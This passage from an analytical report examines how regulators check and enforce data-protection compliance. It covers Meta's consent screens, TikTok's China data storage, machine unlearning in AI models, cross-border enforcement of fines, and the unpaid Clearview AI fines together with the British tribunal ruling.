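Reports that firms write for the regulator need more suspicion. Meta (2026) states that its products have fully complied since March 2024 with the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. But the European Commission, which enforces the law, had already found Meta in breach of it for March to November 2024. Meta has appealed. Such reports can still be used against the firm that wrote them. On December 3, 2026, in a case about scam advertisements, the Commission observed that the risk had stayed much the same through Meta's first four annual risk reports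 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

An audit reveals more if the auditor is independent. Under an earlier FTC order, Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls every two years. PwC reported that the controls were effective from February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook learned about Cambridge Analytica during that period. A DPA can send its own inspectors, but only within its own country, and TikTok was keeping its European data in Singapore and the United States.

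Outsiders can test a firm's software without anyone's permission. In June 2025 researchers at IMDEA Networks in Madrid, Radboud University and KU Leuven showed that the Facebook and Instagram apps on Android phones were receiving signals from Meta's tracking code on web pages opened in the same phone's browser. This let Meta link a person's browsing to their named account even if they had cleared their cookies or used private mode. The tracking stopped on the day the researchers published their findings. Such tests can show what data leaves a phone, but not what the company does with it afterwards.

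A regulator often needs an insider to find out whether a firm has complied. In 2022 BuzzFeed News obtained recordings of more than 80 internal TikTok meetings, in which employees described colleagues in China repeatedly accessing American users' data. User complaints are far more common than leaks and show a regulator where to look, but users can see only what appears on their own screens.

### Meta's changing grounds for targeted advertising

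A firm needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data under the GDPR. Meta has tried three of them for behavioural advertising, meaning ads chosen according to what people do online. The first was that the ads were necessary to perform its contract with users, the second was "legitimate interests", which requires that people's rights not outweigh the firm's interests, and the third is consent.

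| Date | Meta's ground or offer | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Contract | The GDPR took effect |
| April 2023 | Legitimate interests | The DPC's order of December 2022, whose deadline fell that month |
| November 2023 | Consent to full tracking, or pay 9.99 euros a month (12.99 on phones) | A Court of Justice ruling in July, Norway's temporary ban from August 4, the EDPB's decision of October 27 and the approaching DMA |
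| November 2024 | A free third option with "less personalised ads"; subscription cut to 5.99 euros (7.99 on phones) | The Commission's objections under the DMA |
| January 2026 | New screens, on which everyone who picks ads must choose between the two kinds | The Commission's decision of April 2025, a 200 million euro fine and the threat of daily penalties |

The privacy group noyb had complained as soon as the GDPR took effect, and its *Meta (Facebook, Instagram) switching to "Legitimate Interest" for Ads* describes the 2023 switch as replacing one illegal practice with another. noyb was a party to the dispute, but the courts have since agreed with it. In December 2026 the General Court of the European Union found that Meta's breaches continued for several months after the Irish deadline, and that its plan to ask for consent had not yet ended them. A DPA that had only read Meta's privacy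 policy in April 2023 would have recorded a change even though the advertising continued.

Meta said in August 2023 that it would move to consent, but Privacy Laws & Business' *Meta to seek consent for behavioural advertising in the EU* reports that Meta expected no immediate effect on its services. Meta announced the subscription on October 30, three days after the EDPB's decision. Users therefore waited about five and a half years after noyb's complaints for any consent screen, in a market Meta had no serious intention of leaving.

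The screen then raised the question of whether people could really refuse. Clifford Chance's *ECJ in Facebook ruling clarifies interplay between EU competition law and data* (2023) reports that in July 2023 the Court of Justice said a platform's dominance can create an imbalance between it and its users, which bears on whether they can withhold consent without suffering for it. Paying about 120 euros a year to avoid tracking looks like a cost of refusing. Meta argues in *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in Europe* (2023) that the same ruling expressly accepted subscriptions.

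The free option of November 2024 was a larger concession, and the Commission, rather than a DPA, obtained it. Meta says in its compliance report that it negotiated "to avoid significant fines". The DMA allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a firm's average daily worldwide turnover, which for Meta would have been about 22 million dollars on its 2024 revenue.

BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) examines each version of the screens on which Meta offers reduced tracking. In the November 2024 version, people first chose between paying and seeing ads. A message then told them they were "all set", although they hadn't yet reached the choice between full and reduced tracking. BEUC thinks the vast majority never reached it. Meta removed the message in January 2026 but kept the two-step order, and people who pick the reduced option still get ad breaks they can't skip. BEUC also believes that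 the new screens carry over people's earlier setting, which for most would be full tracking.

BEUC coordinated complaints against Meta, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can check its points about the design against the screenshots. Its estimate of how many people missed the choice is a guess, and Meta has the real number. The European Commission (2025) said it planned to ask Meta for evidence on the effect and uptake of the new screens, which would be more useful than any argument about button colours.

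The data collected under the reduced option are also a problem. Meta says it uses what a person looks at in the current session, plus their age, gender, location and how they engage with ads. The General Court has confirmed that location data and data on people's interaction with ads fall within behavioural advertising. If people who choose this option have thereby refused consent, Meta needs another legal ground for using those two kinds of data, and the court has just upheld a ban on the two grounds Meta tried before. Meta could reply that choosing the option is itself a form of consent.

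Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2024), similarly argues that Meta labels "ad personalisation" and "personalisation of the service" as separate purposes, although courts and regulators see a single purpose, behavioural advertising. On that reading, consent to "ad personalisation" alone doesn't cover all the profiling.

As of December 2026, people in the EU can pay, accept full tracking, or accept less personalised ads. The ban on Meta's two earlier grounds stands unless the company appeals to the Court of Justice and wins, but it doesn't settle whether Meta's consent screens are valid. BEUC's members sent complaints about the screens to several DPAs in February 2024, and in March 2026 BEUC was still asking for a decision. The Commission hadn't closed its own case when Meta agreed to the latest screens, a spokesperson told The Current.

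### TikTok's data in China

For three and a half years TikTok told the DPC that it didn't store European users' data in China, and that employees there only had controlled remote access to data held in other countries. In April 2025 it told the DPC that this evidence had been inaccurate. It had discovered in February that some European data had been stored on servers in China.

The DPC had sent its draft decision to the other DPAs on February 21 and adopted the final one on April 30. The decision therefore covers only remote access, and the DPC could do little about the storage except express "deep concern" (Data Protection Commission, 2025). Its long formal inquiry had not uncovered the storage, which it learned about from TikTok.

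Another part of the same case was easy to check, because anyone could read TikTok's privacy policy. The October 2021 version didn't name China among the countries that received data. The December 2022 version did, and the DPC accepted that this breach ended then. The DPC fined TikTok 45 million euros for this breach and 485 million for the transfers themselves.

*Irish watchdog begins probe into TikTok's data transfers to China* (Euronews, 2025) reports TikTok's claim that its teams "proactively discovered" the problem, promptly deleted a "minimal" amount of data and told the regulator. TikTok deserves some credit for reporting the problem, since it could have kept quiet. But it took at least a month to do so after the discovery, and the DPC could cite only TikTok's word that the data were gone when it announced the fine.

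In July 2025 the DPC opened a second inquiry, into the storage. It covers TikTok's duty to cooperate with the regulator as well as the transfers, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers* (2025). Punishing TikTok heavily may discourage the next firm that finds such a mistake from reporting it, but letting the matter go would leave TikTok unpunished for misleading a regulator. Under the GDPR, a DPA setting a fine must consider how it learned of the breach, so the DPC could fine TikTok for the false evidence and reduce the amount because TikTok corrected it.

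### Google v CNIL and compliance in one territory

A firm that complies fully in Europe may be doing nothing elsewhere, and EU law often allows that. Since 2014 Europeans have been able to ask search engines to remove certain links from the results for their name. Google removed the links from its European sites but not from google.com. In 2015 the French DPA, the CNIL, ordered it to remove them worldwide. Google refused but offered to hide them from anyone who appeared to be searching from the country of the person who had made the request. The CNIL fined it 100,000 euros in March 2016.

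The Court of Justice sided largely with Google on September 24, 2019, in *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17). EU law requires a search engine to remove the links from its versions for all member states, and to use measures that prevent or at least seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions. The court said EU law neither requires nor forbids worldwide removal, so a national authority might order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in March 2020, finding that French law gave the CNIL no power to order worldwide removal.

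The ruling makes checking a little harder. A DPA can't just look for the link on google.com, because the link may lawfully be there for a reader in Tokyo. It has to search from several places inside the EU and then judge whether the barrier discourages an ordinary person from reaching the link, which is a much vaguer test than whether the page exists.

In September 2025 Meta announced that British users could either pay or accept full tracking, without the free middle option it gives people in the EU. Britain's consent rules are almost identical to the EU's, but Meta doesn't have to deal with the European Commission there.

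### What measurement studies have found

Researchers can test this on a larger scale by having software visit thousands of websites and record which outside companies each page contacts. Many of those companies track people from site to site.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Sites substantially cut their contacts with outside companies, even those the GDPR didn't bind. This is some of the best evidence for the Brussels Effect in data protection, though it covers only the first six months.

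In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but the sites were still using fewer advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. This suggests that firms kept up the change where they expected to be checked.

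In a newer study with a proper comparison group, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024), Miller, Lukic and Skiera compared 294 publishers, some subject to the GDPR and some not, from May 2017 to December 2019. Tracking grew in both groups, but more slowly among publishers subject to the law, which ended up with about four fewer trackers each, or 15% fewer, than they would otherwise have had. If the other publishers also used fewer trackers because of the GDPR, as the first study implies, the true effect was larger.

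The number of trackers on a site is weak evidence of whether it respects a refusal. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) built software that finds a site's cookie notice, works out what choices it offers, clicks through it and examines the cookies that follow. They ran it on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that offered a way to reject cookies, 65% probably went on collecting data after the software had rejected them. The figure is uncertain because the software has to infer what each cookie is for and will sometimes be wrong. Even if it were wrong about half of those sites, about a third of the sites that offered a way to reject cookies would still be ignoring refusals six years after the GDPR took effect.

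All four studies look at websites from outside. Most of the sites are small compared with Meta or Google, and a large platform that tracks people inside its own app would hardly show up in the studies.

### Removing personal data from an AI model

A DPA can at least ask a firm to show that it has deleted a database record, but a trained AI model contains no such record. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. No single weight corresponds to a particular person, yet the model can sometimes repeat a phone number or address from that text.

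Regulators have disagreed about what this means in law. Hamburg's DPA argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so the right to erasure covers the system's inputs and outputs but not the model. The EDPB took a stricter view that December in Opinion 28/2024, which the DPC had requested. It said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting people's data out of it, by direct extraction or by asking it questions, is insignificant. DPAs have to judge this case by case from the firm's documentation. If the training was unlawful, they can order the firm to retrain the model, or to erase the data or even the model.

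If a DPA gives such an order, the firm's cleanest option is to retrain the model without the data, which can cost as much as training it the first time. The cheaper option is "unlearning", further training meant to make the model forget the data, but the forgetting can be superficial. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to remove material without damaging the model's other abilities. The treated models kept on average 21% of what they were supposed to have forgotten. After quantization, a routine step that stores the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run, that share rose to 83%. A regulator that tested only the unquantized models would have greatly underestimated how much of the material could be recovered.

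Proving that a firm has removed data from a model is harder than removing it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) showed that training with a given record and training without it can produce the same weights. Nobody can therefore establish from the weights alone that a record was never used, or that the firm has removed its influence. An auditor can instead verify which data went into training and which steps the firm ran. This requires access to the firm's training records, which for most large models are outside the DPA's country.

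Destroying the whole model avoids the technical question. In January 2025 South Korea's PIPC ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model built with data on users of Kakao Pay, a Korean service. The FTC imposed a similar order on Everalbum, an American photo-storage company, in 2021, and required a statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that the models were gone. That requirement deters executives within reach of American courts. It would be less useful to a Korean regulator dealing with a company in Hangzhou, which could keep a copy without the regulator finding out. In the terms of the model, *d* is close to zero here, and even a very valuable market may not make up for it.

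### Signs of real compliance

No single test separates a firm that has changed from one that has only said so, but some signs are more reliable than others:

- The data leaving people's phones and browsers changes, and not just the wording of the privacy policy.
- Refusing takes no more steps than agreeing, and a noticeable share of people refuse.
- The firm expects to lose money. In April 2025 Meta warned investors that changes to its ads model could significantly reduce its European revenue, and companies can be sued for misleading investors.
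- Someone whom the firm neither chose nor paid can repeat the test and get the same result.
- The firm reports its own mistakes within days, with the date on which it found them.
- The change is still there a year later, when the regulator has moved on to another case.

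## Asking courts in the firm's home country to enforce the fine

A regulator has nothing to check if the firm ignores it from the start. Locatefamily.com, a website that lists people's contact details, disclosed the data of about 700,000 Dutch people without their knowledge, according to ComplyCloud's summary of the case. The Dutch DPA received several complaints that the site hadn't answered requests for erasure, and in 2021 it announced a 525,000 euro fine because the site had no EU representative.

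Kastlová treats the site as an American company with no assets in Europe, but she also notes that in such cases a data-protection authority may be unable to identify the company.

In the earlier model's terms, *A* and *V* are both zero, as they were for the invented scraper, so defying the regulator costs nothing. If courts in the firm's home country collected the fine, everything the firm owned there would count towards *A*. With a fine of 100, a compliance cost of 30 and at least 100 in assets at home, the scraper would comply once the chance of collection passed 30%. Regulators in small countries would gain the most, because they would no longer need a market that the firm cared about.

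### The rule against enforcing foreign penalties

International law doesn't oblige a state to recognise another state's administrative decisions. Without a treaty, recognition depends on each country's own law, and courts in most countries refuse to collect foreign fines and taxes. *Dicey, Morris and Collins on the Conflict of Laws*, the leading English textbook on the subject, states a broader rule for English courts, which won't enforce a foreign state's "penal, revenue or other public law". A data-protection fine would fall under "other public law" even if it weren't penal.

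The United States has no treaty in force on enforcing foreign court judgments, and state law mostly governs the question. By April 2024, 38 states had adopted one of two versions of a uniform act on foreign money judgments. Both exclude judgments for taxes, fines and other penalties, and courts in the remaining states follow much the same rule under case law. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of American law influence judges, wrote in 1987 that courts were "not required" to enforce foreign penalties, and in 2018 that courts do not enforce them unless a statute or an international agreement authorises it.

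Judges have justified the rule by saying they shouldn't advance a foreign government's interests. They also don't want to review another country's public policy and risk giving offence.

### Punishment or compensation

Enforcement then depends on what counts as a penalty. The American test comes from *Huntington v. Attrill*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1892. Attrill, a company director, had signed a false certificate about the company's capital, which made him personally liable for its debts under New York law. Huntington, a creditor, won a judgment in New York and tried to collect in Maryland, where the courts refused because they considered the New York law penal.

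The Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether the purpose was "to punish an offence against the public justice of the State" or to give the injured person a remedy. Huntington was getting his own money back, so the judgment was not penal. The Privy Council in London reached the same result when Huntington pursued Attrill in Ontario.

This test does not depend on how the law is labelled or who the plaintiff is. A civil award to a private person can be penal, as punitive damages are, and a debt owed to a government can be compensatory.

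The Locatefamily fine fails the test because the money would go to the Dutch state and none of it to the 700,000 people. The GDPR also requires fines to be "dissuasive", which nearly makes them punitive by definition. Kastlová concludes that such a fine would almost certainly be unenforceable in the United States, even if a Dutch court confirmed it, because it would still be a punishment.

Kastlová sees one theoretical way to enforce the fine. The newer uniform act allows courts to recognise judgments outside its scope out of "comity", the respect that one country's courts show another's. American courts regularly do this for judgments that settle a person's legal status, for instance, but she knows of no case in which one has done it for a foreign penalty.

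### Yahoo, Ryckman and Rosenthal

The closest precedent is Yahoo's dispute with the French groups that had sued it over Nazi memorabilia. The French court had set penalties for each day of delay but never imposed them. Yahoo sued in California and won on free-speech grounds, but in 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit. The lead opinion still said it was "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce the French penalties if they were ever imposed, because they were payable to the government and not meant to compensate the groups.

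Only three of the eleven judges joined that part of the opinion, and the remark wasn't a ruling on an actual penalty. It is still good evidence, because the rule behind it is old and nobody has produced a case that contradicts it.

In *Alberta Securities Commission v. Ryckman* (2001), by contrast, an American court helped a foreign regulator collect money. The Canadian commission had found that Ryckman committed securities fraud, banned him from trading and charged him nearly 500,000 dollars for the cost of its investigation. An Arizona court recognised the debt.

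Kastlová warns against reading too much into this. The commission had filed its order with a Canadian court, which gave the order the force of a judgment. The commission's hearings also resembled a trial, and it had not fined him.

*Rosenthal*, a New York case from 1962, involved an order issued by an administrative body. German authorities had paid an award to a former German national, later revoked it and demanded the money back. The New York court enforced the demand because the German state was recovering its own loss and the defendant had not used an opportunity to contest the order in court. The same year, New York's highest court had refused to enforce a tax debt assessed by Philadelphia's authorities. The *Rosenthal* judges distinguished the two cases by the kind of debt, and said it didn't matter that the order came from an agency rather than a court.

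So a DPA's status as a regulator probably isn't what stops American courts from enforcing its fines. If its national law let it bill a firm for the cost of an investigation, and the firm had a fair chance to appeal, an American court might well enforce the bill. This looks like the most practical idea in Kastlová's report, though the bill would often be too small to deter anybody.

### Google v. Equustek

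A DPA may care more about enforcing its order to stop the violation than about collecting the fine. American courts do sometimes enforce foreign orders of this kind, but they choose the remedy under their own law and refuse any order that is "repugnant" to American public policy.

*Google v. Equustek* shows how an American statute can hinder enforcement. Equustek, a small Canadian maker of industrial networking equipment, accused a former distributor of passing off Equustek's products as its own and misusing Equustek's trade secrets. The distributor left the province and kept selling online. In June 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide.

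Google went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement in the United States that November. The judge relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what other people publish. Equustek hadn't defended the case, so the ruling is a weak precedent.

The California ruling also did little to help Google in Canada. In 2018 a court in British Columbia refused to change the order, because nothing in American law required Google to keep listing the sites. Google was protected in the United States, but it had a business in Canada and remained bound by the Canadian order. Locatefamily has no business in the Netherlands, so if an American court refused to enforce the fine, the Dutch DPA would have no way to collect it.

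### Whether the targeting test is lawful

A foreign court could also object that the GDPR should not have applied to the firm. If a state's claim to regulate conduct abroad exceeds what international law allows, its attempts to enforce that claim are also unlawful, and foreign courts have a better reason to refuse enforcement.

The usual justification for Article 3(2) of the GDPR is the effects doctrine, which allows a state to regulate foreign conduct that has effects at home. The accepted versions of the doctrine require a substantial effect, but Article 3(2) doesn't, so a Peruvian shop that advertises scarves in Belgium and sells three of them has to follow the GDPR. Kastlová calls the lawfulness of this "questionable at best".

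The other grounds for jurisdiction fit badly. A state can sometimes claim jurisdiction because the victim is its national, but Article 3(2) protects anyone in the EU, including tourists. A state can also act against foreign conduct that threatens the state itself, but a people-search website hardly poses such a threat.

Those who defend the test have three main replies:

- So many countries now make similar claims in their own data-protection laws that the practice reflects a general principle of law, one of the recognised sources of international law.
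- The protective principle, which covers threats to the state, should extend to the fundamental rights of the people in it. Kuner thinks this stretches the principle too far.
- Technology has changed how companies act, and the law's ambition is the same as before. A firm once had to be in Amsterdam to do there what it can now do from California.

The third reply seems the best, and American law has a similar rule. A state's courts may hear a claim against an outside company that deliberately does business in the state, if the claim arises from that business. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to Ford in 2021, though it expressly left open how the rule applies to internet transactions. An American judge should therefore readily accept that a shop advertising in Belgium is subject to Belgian jurisdiction over its sales there. Jurisdiction based on monitoring is harder to defend on this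 ground, because a DPA doesn't have to prove that the firm meant to reach Europeans.

Kastlová doubts that Locatefamily had the "minimum contacts" with the Netherlands that an American court would look for, because she presumes that it only gathered public data from the internet and published it. Her doubt makes no practical difference to the fine, which an American court would refuse to enforce anyway because it is a penalty. It matters much more to people who sue for compensation.

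### Private claims for damages

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that this right serves to compensate and not to punish, which is what the *Huntington* test requires. Kastlová therefore suggests that DPAs consider advising complainants to bring their own claims in court.

In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about 100 euros in damages for the mere loss of control over data scraped from Facebook. At that rate, 700,000 Dutch people would be owed 70 million euros, about 133 times the fine. A claim for 100 euros is too small to justify hiring an American lawyer, so people would have to claim as a group. Dutch law has allowed collective actions for damages since 2020, but somebody would have to pay for one against a defendant who may be impossible to find.

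An American court asked to collect the fine would also check that the firm had proper notice and enough contact with the Netherlands. A firm that takes part in the Dutch case without disputing jurisdiction has probably lost the right to dispute it later, so a firm with nothing in Europe is better off not taking part. American courts won't enforce foreign defamation judgments from countries that protect speech less, and their definition of defamation includes other claims for injury caused by speech. Locatefamily could argue that publishing an address is speech.

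The 2019 Hague convention on enforcing civil judgments doesn't solve this. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and it excludes administrative matters and "privacy", though it's unclear how much that term covers. Even if someone collected on a judgment, the money would pay for past harm but wouldn't take the site down.

### Help from American authorities

The FTC is usually the best American authority for a DPA to approach. Under the SAFE WEB Act, it can demand documents and testimony on a foreign regulator's behalf. The Act requires a risk of harm to a significant number of people, a foreign regulator that is willing to help the FTC in return, and no conflict with the American public interest. The FTC has also had a memorandum of understanding with the Dutch DPA since 2019, but it isn't binding and covers only practices that are unlawful in both countries.

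American law has no equivalent of the duty to appoint an EU representative, so the FTC couldn't help with the breach for which the Dutch DPA fined Locatefamily. It might look into the unanswered erasure requests if it thought ignoring them was unfair or deceptive, but it would be bringing its own case under American law. Either way, it can't collect the Dutch fine. California's privacy agency can also work with foreign regulators and has signed a declaration of cooperation with the French DPA.

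The EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, to which Meta moved its transfers, gives DPAs somewhat more help from US authorities. To receive personal data from Europe under it, American companies must publicly promise to follow its privacy principles, and the FTC can enforce the promise. A DPA can refer a suspect company to the US Department of Commerce, which should report back within 90 days. Some companies also agree to follow advice from a panel of DPAs. If one of them hasn't complied after 25 days and has no good explanation, the panel can refer the case to the FTC.

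The framework binds only companies that sign up, and they promise to follow its principles rather than the GDPR. Locatefamily hadn't signed up, and a company that takes its data from public web pages has little reason to. The framework has no provision for collecting European fines.

Criminal assistance treaties between the United States and EU countries are binding, unlike the FTC's memoranda. A DPA can use them only if it expects its case to lead to a prosecution or a referral to prosecutors. That rules out cases over a missing representative, for which the GDPR provides an administrative fine. An Italian case might qualify, since ignoring the Garante's orders can be a crime in Italy, but the treaties would help prosecutors pursue the crime and wouldn't help the Garante collect its administrative fine.

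### The United Kingdom and China

Before Kastlová's work, the EDPB's *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations* (2023) had examined the UK, California and China. Kastlová rejects its suggestion that the American "act of state" doctrine might help a DPA. The doctrine stops American courts from questioning what a foreign government does in its own territory, but gives them no reason to help that government collect money in the United States.

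The English rule against enforcing foreign public law would stop a Dutch fine in the UK, even though the UK ought to be the easiest of the three because its data-protection law is nearly the same as the EU's. A DPA would do better to ask the ICO to help with the investigation, or to open its own case if British people are also affected.

Enforcing a fine in China is harder. Its courts recognise foreign court judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, but a DPA's fine isn't a court judgment. Article 41 of the PIPL also forbids companies to give foreign enforcement bodies personal data stored in China without official approval, so a European regulator might not even get the evidence it needs.

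### Cooperation between regulators

DPAs hardly use the cooperation that the law already allows. *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (Kastlová, 2026) draws on answers from 18 authorities in the European Economic Area and in countries whose data protection the EU recognises as adequate. Half reported at most one case of formal cooperation with an authority outside the area in five years. Most could in theory use their investigative powers for a foreign authority, but none had done so.

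Some of the obstacles are legal. The French DPA needs an international agreement concluded by its foreign ministry before it can help, the Swiss one needs a guarantee of reciprocity, and the Canadian one can share information only about conduct that resembles a breach of Canadian law. Others are more mundane. One authority has a single inspector and no international department, and some DPAs treat nearly everything they learn as confidential even though their law doesn't require it.

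In 2024 and 2025, the British and Canadian privacy regulators cooperated on an investigation of a data breach at 23andMe, an American genetic-testing company. They also wrote a joint letter to the trustees handling its bankruptcy. The British regulator, the ICO, then fined the company £2.31 million under British law, but had to pursue the money by itself.

Competition authorities cooperate far more than DPAs do. Their governments have formal agreements, and companies planning a merger often let authorities in several countries share confidential files to get a quick approval. A company under investigation for misusing personal data has no such reason to help. Kastlová thinks DPAs should copy the competition agreements, which seems sensible for investigations. But none of the common provisions she lists obliges one country to collect another's fines, so even competition authorities, whose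 cooperation is more mature, haven't solved this problem.

Her main remedy is for governments to agree to enforce each other's data-protection decisions as if they were domestic ones, perhaps starting with the formal delivery of documents. The idea is plausible, since most countries already have a treaty obligation to enforce foreign arbitration awards.

Fines are more delicate, because under reciprocity European courts would have to collect foreign fines too. In 2022 a Moscow court fined Google 15 million roubles for refusing to store Russians' data in Russia. Few people in Dublin would want an Irish court to take that money from Google's Irish company. The rule that protects Locatefamily from the Dutch DPA also protects Google from its Russian counterpart.

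Governments could avoid the problem by choosing which countries they make agreements with. The EDPB has been meeting since October 2024 with the DPAs of fifteen countries that have an EU adequacy decision, and those countries would be the natural candidates. An agreement with Japan or Switzerland seems achievable in time. An agreement with the United States would matter most because so many of the firms are American, but for the same reason its government would have the most to lose.

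## Pursuing a firm with no local presence: Clearview AI

European regulators have no such agreement for pursuing Clearview AI, the American face-recognition company that the Dutch DPA fined in 2024. Clearview is based in New York and has no office or known assets in Europe. Five authorities have fined it a total of about 105 million euros since 2022. It is fighting the British fine in court and has paid none of the others. Clearview matches the earlier model's invented scraper with nothing to lose, so the case is a good test of what a regulator can do when *A* and *V* are both close to zero.

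### A search engine for faces

The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the main British judgment on the company, describes how its product works. Clearview's programs crawl the public web and copy photographs, along with details such as the page's address, the caption, and the name on a social-media profile. They discard pictures without faces. An algorithm turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar faces. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the system compares its vector with the stored ones and returns up to 120 likely matches, with links to the pages they came from.

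Clearview AI's database held over 20 billion images in October 2022. By May 2025 it held more than 60 billion, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces").

Clearview once gave private companies access, including the department store Macy's. It now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. Most of these clients are American, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out deportations, is among the biggest. In 2022 it also had clients in Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic. Its only British users ran 721 searches during a trial between June 2019 and March 2020.

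After the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said that the company "does not have any customers in the Netherlands or the EU". A firm without EU customers can still fall under Article 3(2) of the GDPR if it monitors people's behaviour in the EU.

Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had a more practical objection. He said the company can't delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is a French citizen. The GDPR depends on where people are, not on their citizenship, but location is also hard to establish. In January 2022 Clearview estimated that only 2% of its images carried data showing where they were taken.

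### The fines

| Authority | Decision | Sum | Collected so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 (about €9 million) | Nothing; under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Nothing |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million, for ignoring the 2022 order | Nothing |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Nothing |

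*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and the Italian outlet IrpiMedia, reports that Clearview had paid nothing toward its EU fines by April 2025. Vlačihová's 2026 article still describes Europe as regulating without collecting fines. Two other authorities ruled against the company without fining it. Hamburg's DPA ordered it to delete one complainant's data in 2021, and Austria's found its processing unlawful in 2023.

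The second French penalty shows how little a daily fine adds against such a firm. France's DPA, the CNIL, had ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France and delete what it held within two months, or be charged 100,000 euros for each day of delay. The 5.2 million euro penalty covered 52 days. A daily charge makes delay expensive for a company like Amazon, which expects to pay in the end, but Clearview didn't expect to pay.

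Some authorities could not deliver their documents to Clearview. Greece's DPA sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York. According to an internal document of September 2024, nobody from Clearview came to collect it. Italy tried through its own consulate and got no reply. Its state lawyers then suggested hiring an American law firm.

Greece's DPA hadn't expected Clearview to pay. Two of its officials told Solomon that it had considered only a reprimand, then chose the highest fine available to show how seriously it took the case. One of them called this a strategy of "name and shame". That is a reasonable use of a fine that nobody can collect, but it works only if the company minds the publicity, and Clearview sells to police forces and immigration officers, who may not be put off by it.

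American courts won't enforce these fines, and even if they did, Clearview might be unable to pay. A retired judge who mediated an American lawsuit against the company attested that it couldn't pay a judgment of even tens of millions of dollars. The EU penalties alone total 95.7 million euros, nearly half of the company's estimated value of 225 million dollars in January 2024. Full collection would probably bankrupt Clearview, which might end the scraping or lead to the database being put up for sale.

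### The British case

Britain is the only one of the five countries where Clearview has gone to court. The British regulator, the ICO, announced in July 2020 that it was investigating the company together with its Australian counterpart. The next year, the charity Privacy International and other groups complained about Clearview in five jurisdictions. In May 2022 the ICO imposed the fine and issued an enforcement notice requiring the company to stop collecting British residents' data and delete what it had. Clearview appealed that June, arguing among other things that the ICO had no power over it.

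The First-tier Tribunal heard only that question, in November 2022, and took until October 2023 to decide it, for which it apologised. It reasoned in four steps:

- Clearview's customers monitor people's behaviour, because they use the results to work out what someone has done, whom they know and where to arrest them.
- Clearview itself does not, because turning faces into numbers reveals nothing about behaviour.
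- Clearview's work is nevertheless "related to" its customers' monitoring, and Article 3(2)(b) asks for no more than that.
- The GDPR excludes processing in the course of activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the police and security work of foreign states is outside it.

The ICO lost the case at the last step. Clearview had focused its argument on the territorial question, which the tribunal decided against it, but won on an exclusion it had barely argued.

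Three judges of the Upper Tribunal heard the ICO's appeal in June 2025 and reversed the decision on October 6. They held that the exclusion covers only the powers that EU member states kept when they gave others to the Union. Lawyers on both sides had compared the EU to a members' club, and the judges thought it would be strange for a club's rules to deal with non-members. Foreign governments don't need the exclusion, because international law already protects them from British regulators. That protection did not extend to Clearview, a private company selling a service, which accepted that it was neither a state nor the agent of one.

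The judges also found that Clearview monitors behaviour. They compared it to a hotel with a camera in the lobby, which monitors the guests even if nobody watches the recording, because the hotel made the recording to have it available. Clearview files its pictures by person, as anyone interested in people's behaviour would. The evidence included its material on one man, which showed him with a child, smoking, holding a large quantity of dollar bills, with a handgun tucked into his belt, and in more than one police mugshot. All of this was available before any customer searched for him.

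The Upper Tribunal agreed with the lower tribunal on the meaning of "related to". A firm can fall under the GDPR because its processing serves another party's monitoring, even if that party is a foreign police force outside British regulators' jurisdiction.

Clearview had also used the difficulty of enforcement as a legal argument. English courts presume that Parliament doesn't mean to bind foreigners abroad, partly because trying would be futile, so Clearview's barrister asked the judges to read the GDPR as narrowly as its wording allowed. They refused because the legislators had expressly made the law apply abroad. This seems right, because if the chance of collecting a fine limited what the law covered, a firm could escape the GDPR by keeping its money out of regulators' reach.

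The ICO lost one point, its attempt to rely on the 2019–20 trial as well, because it had not pursued that argument properly before the first tribunal. The trial's 721 searches by British users were a much simpler link to Britain than anything the judges had to construct, but they would have supported jurisdiction only over that period.

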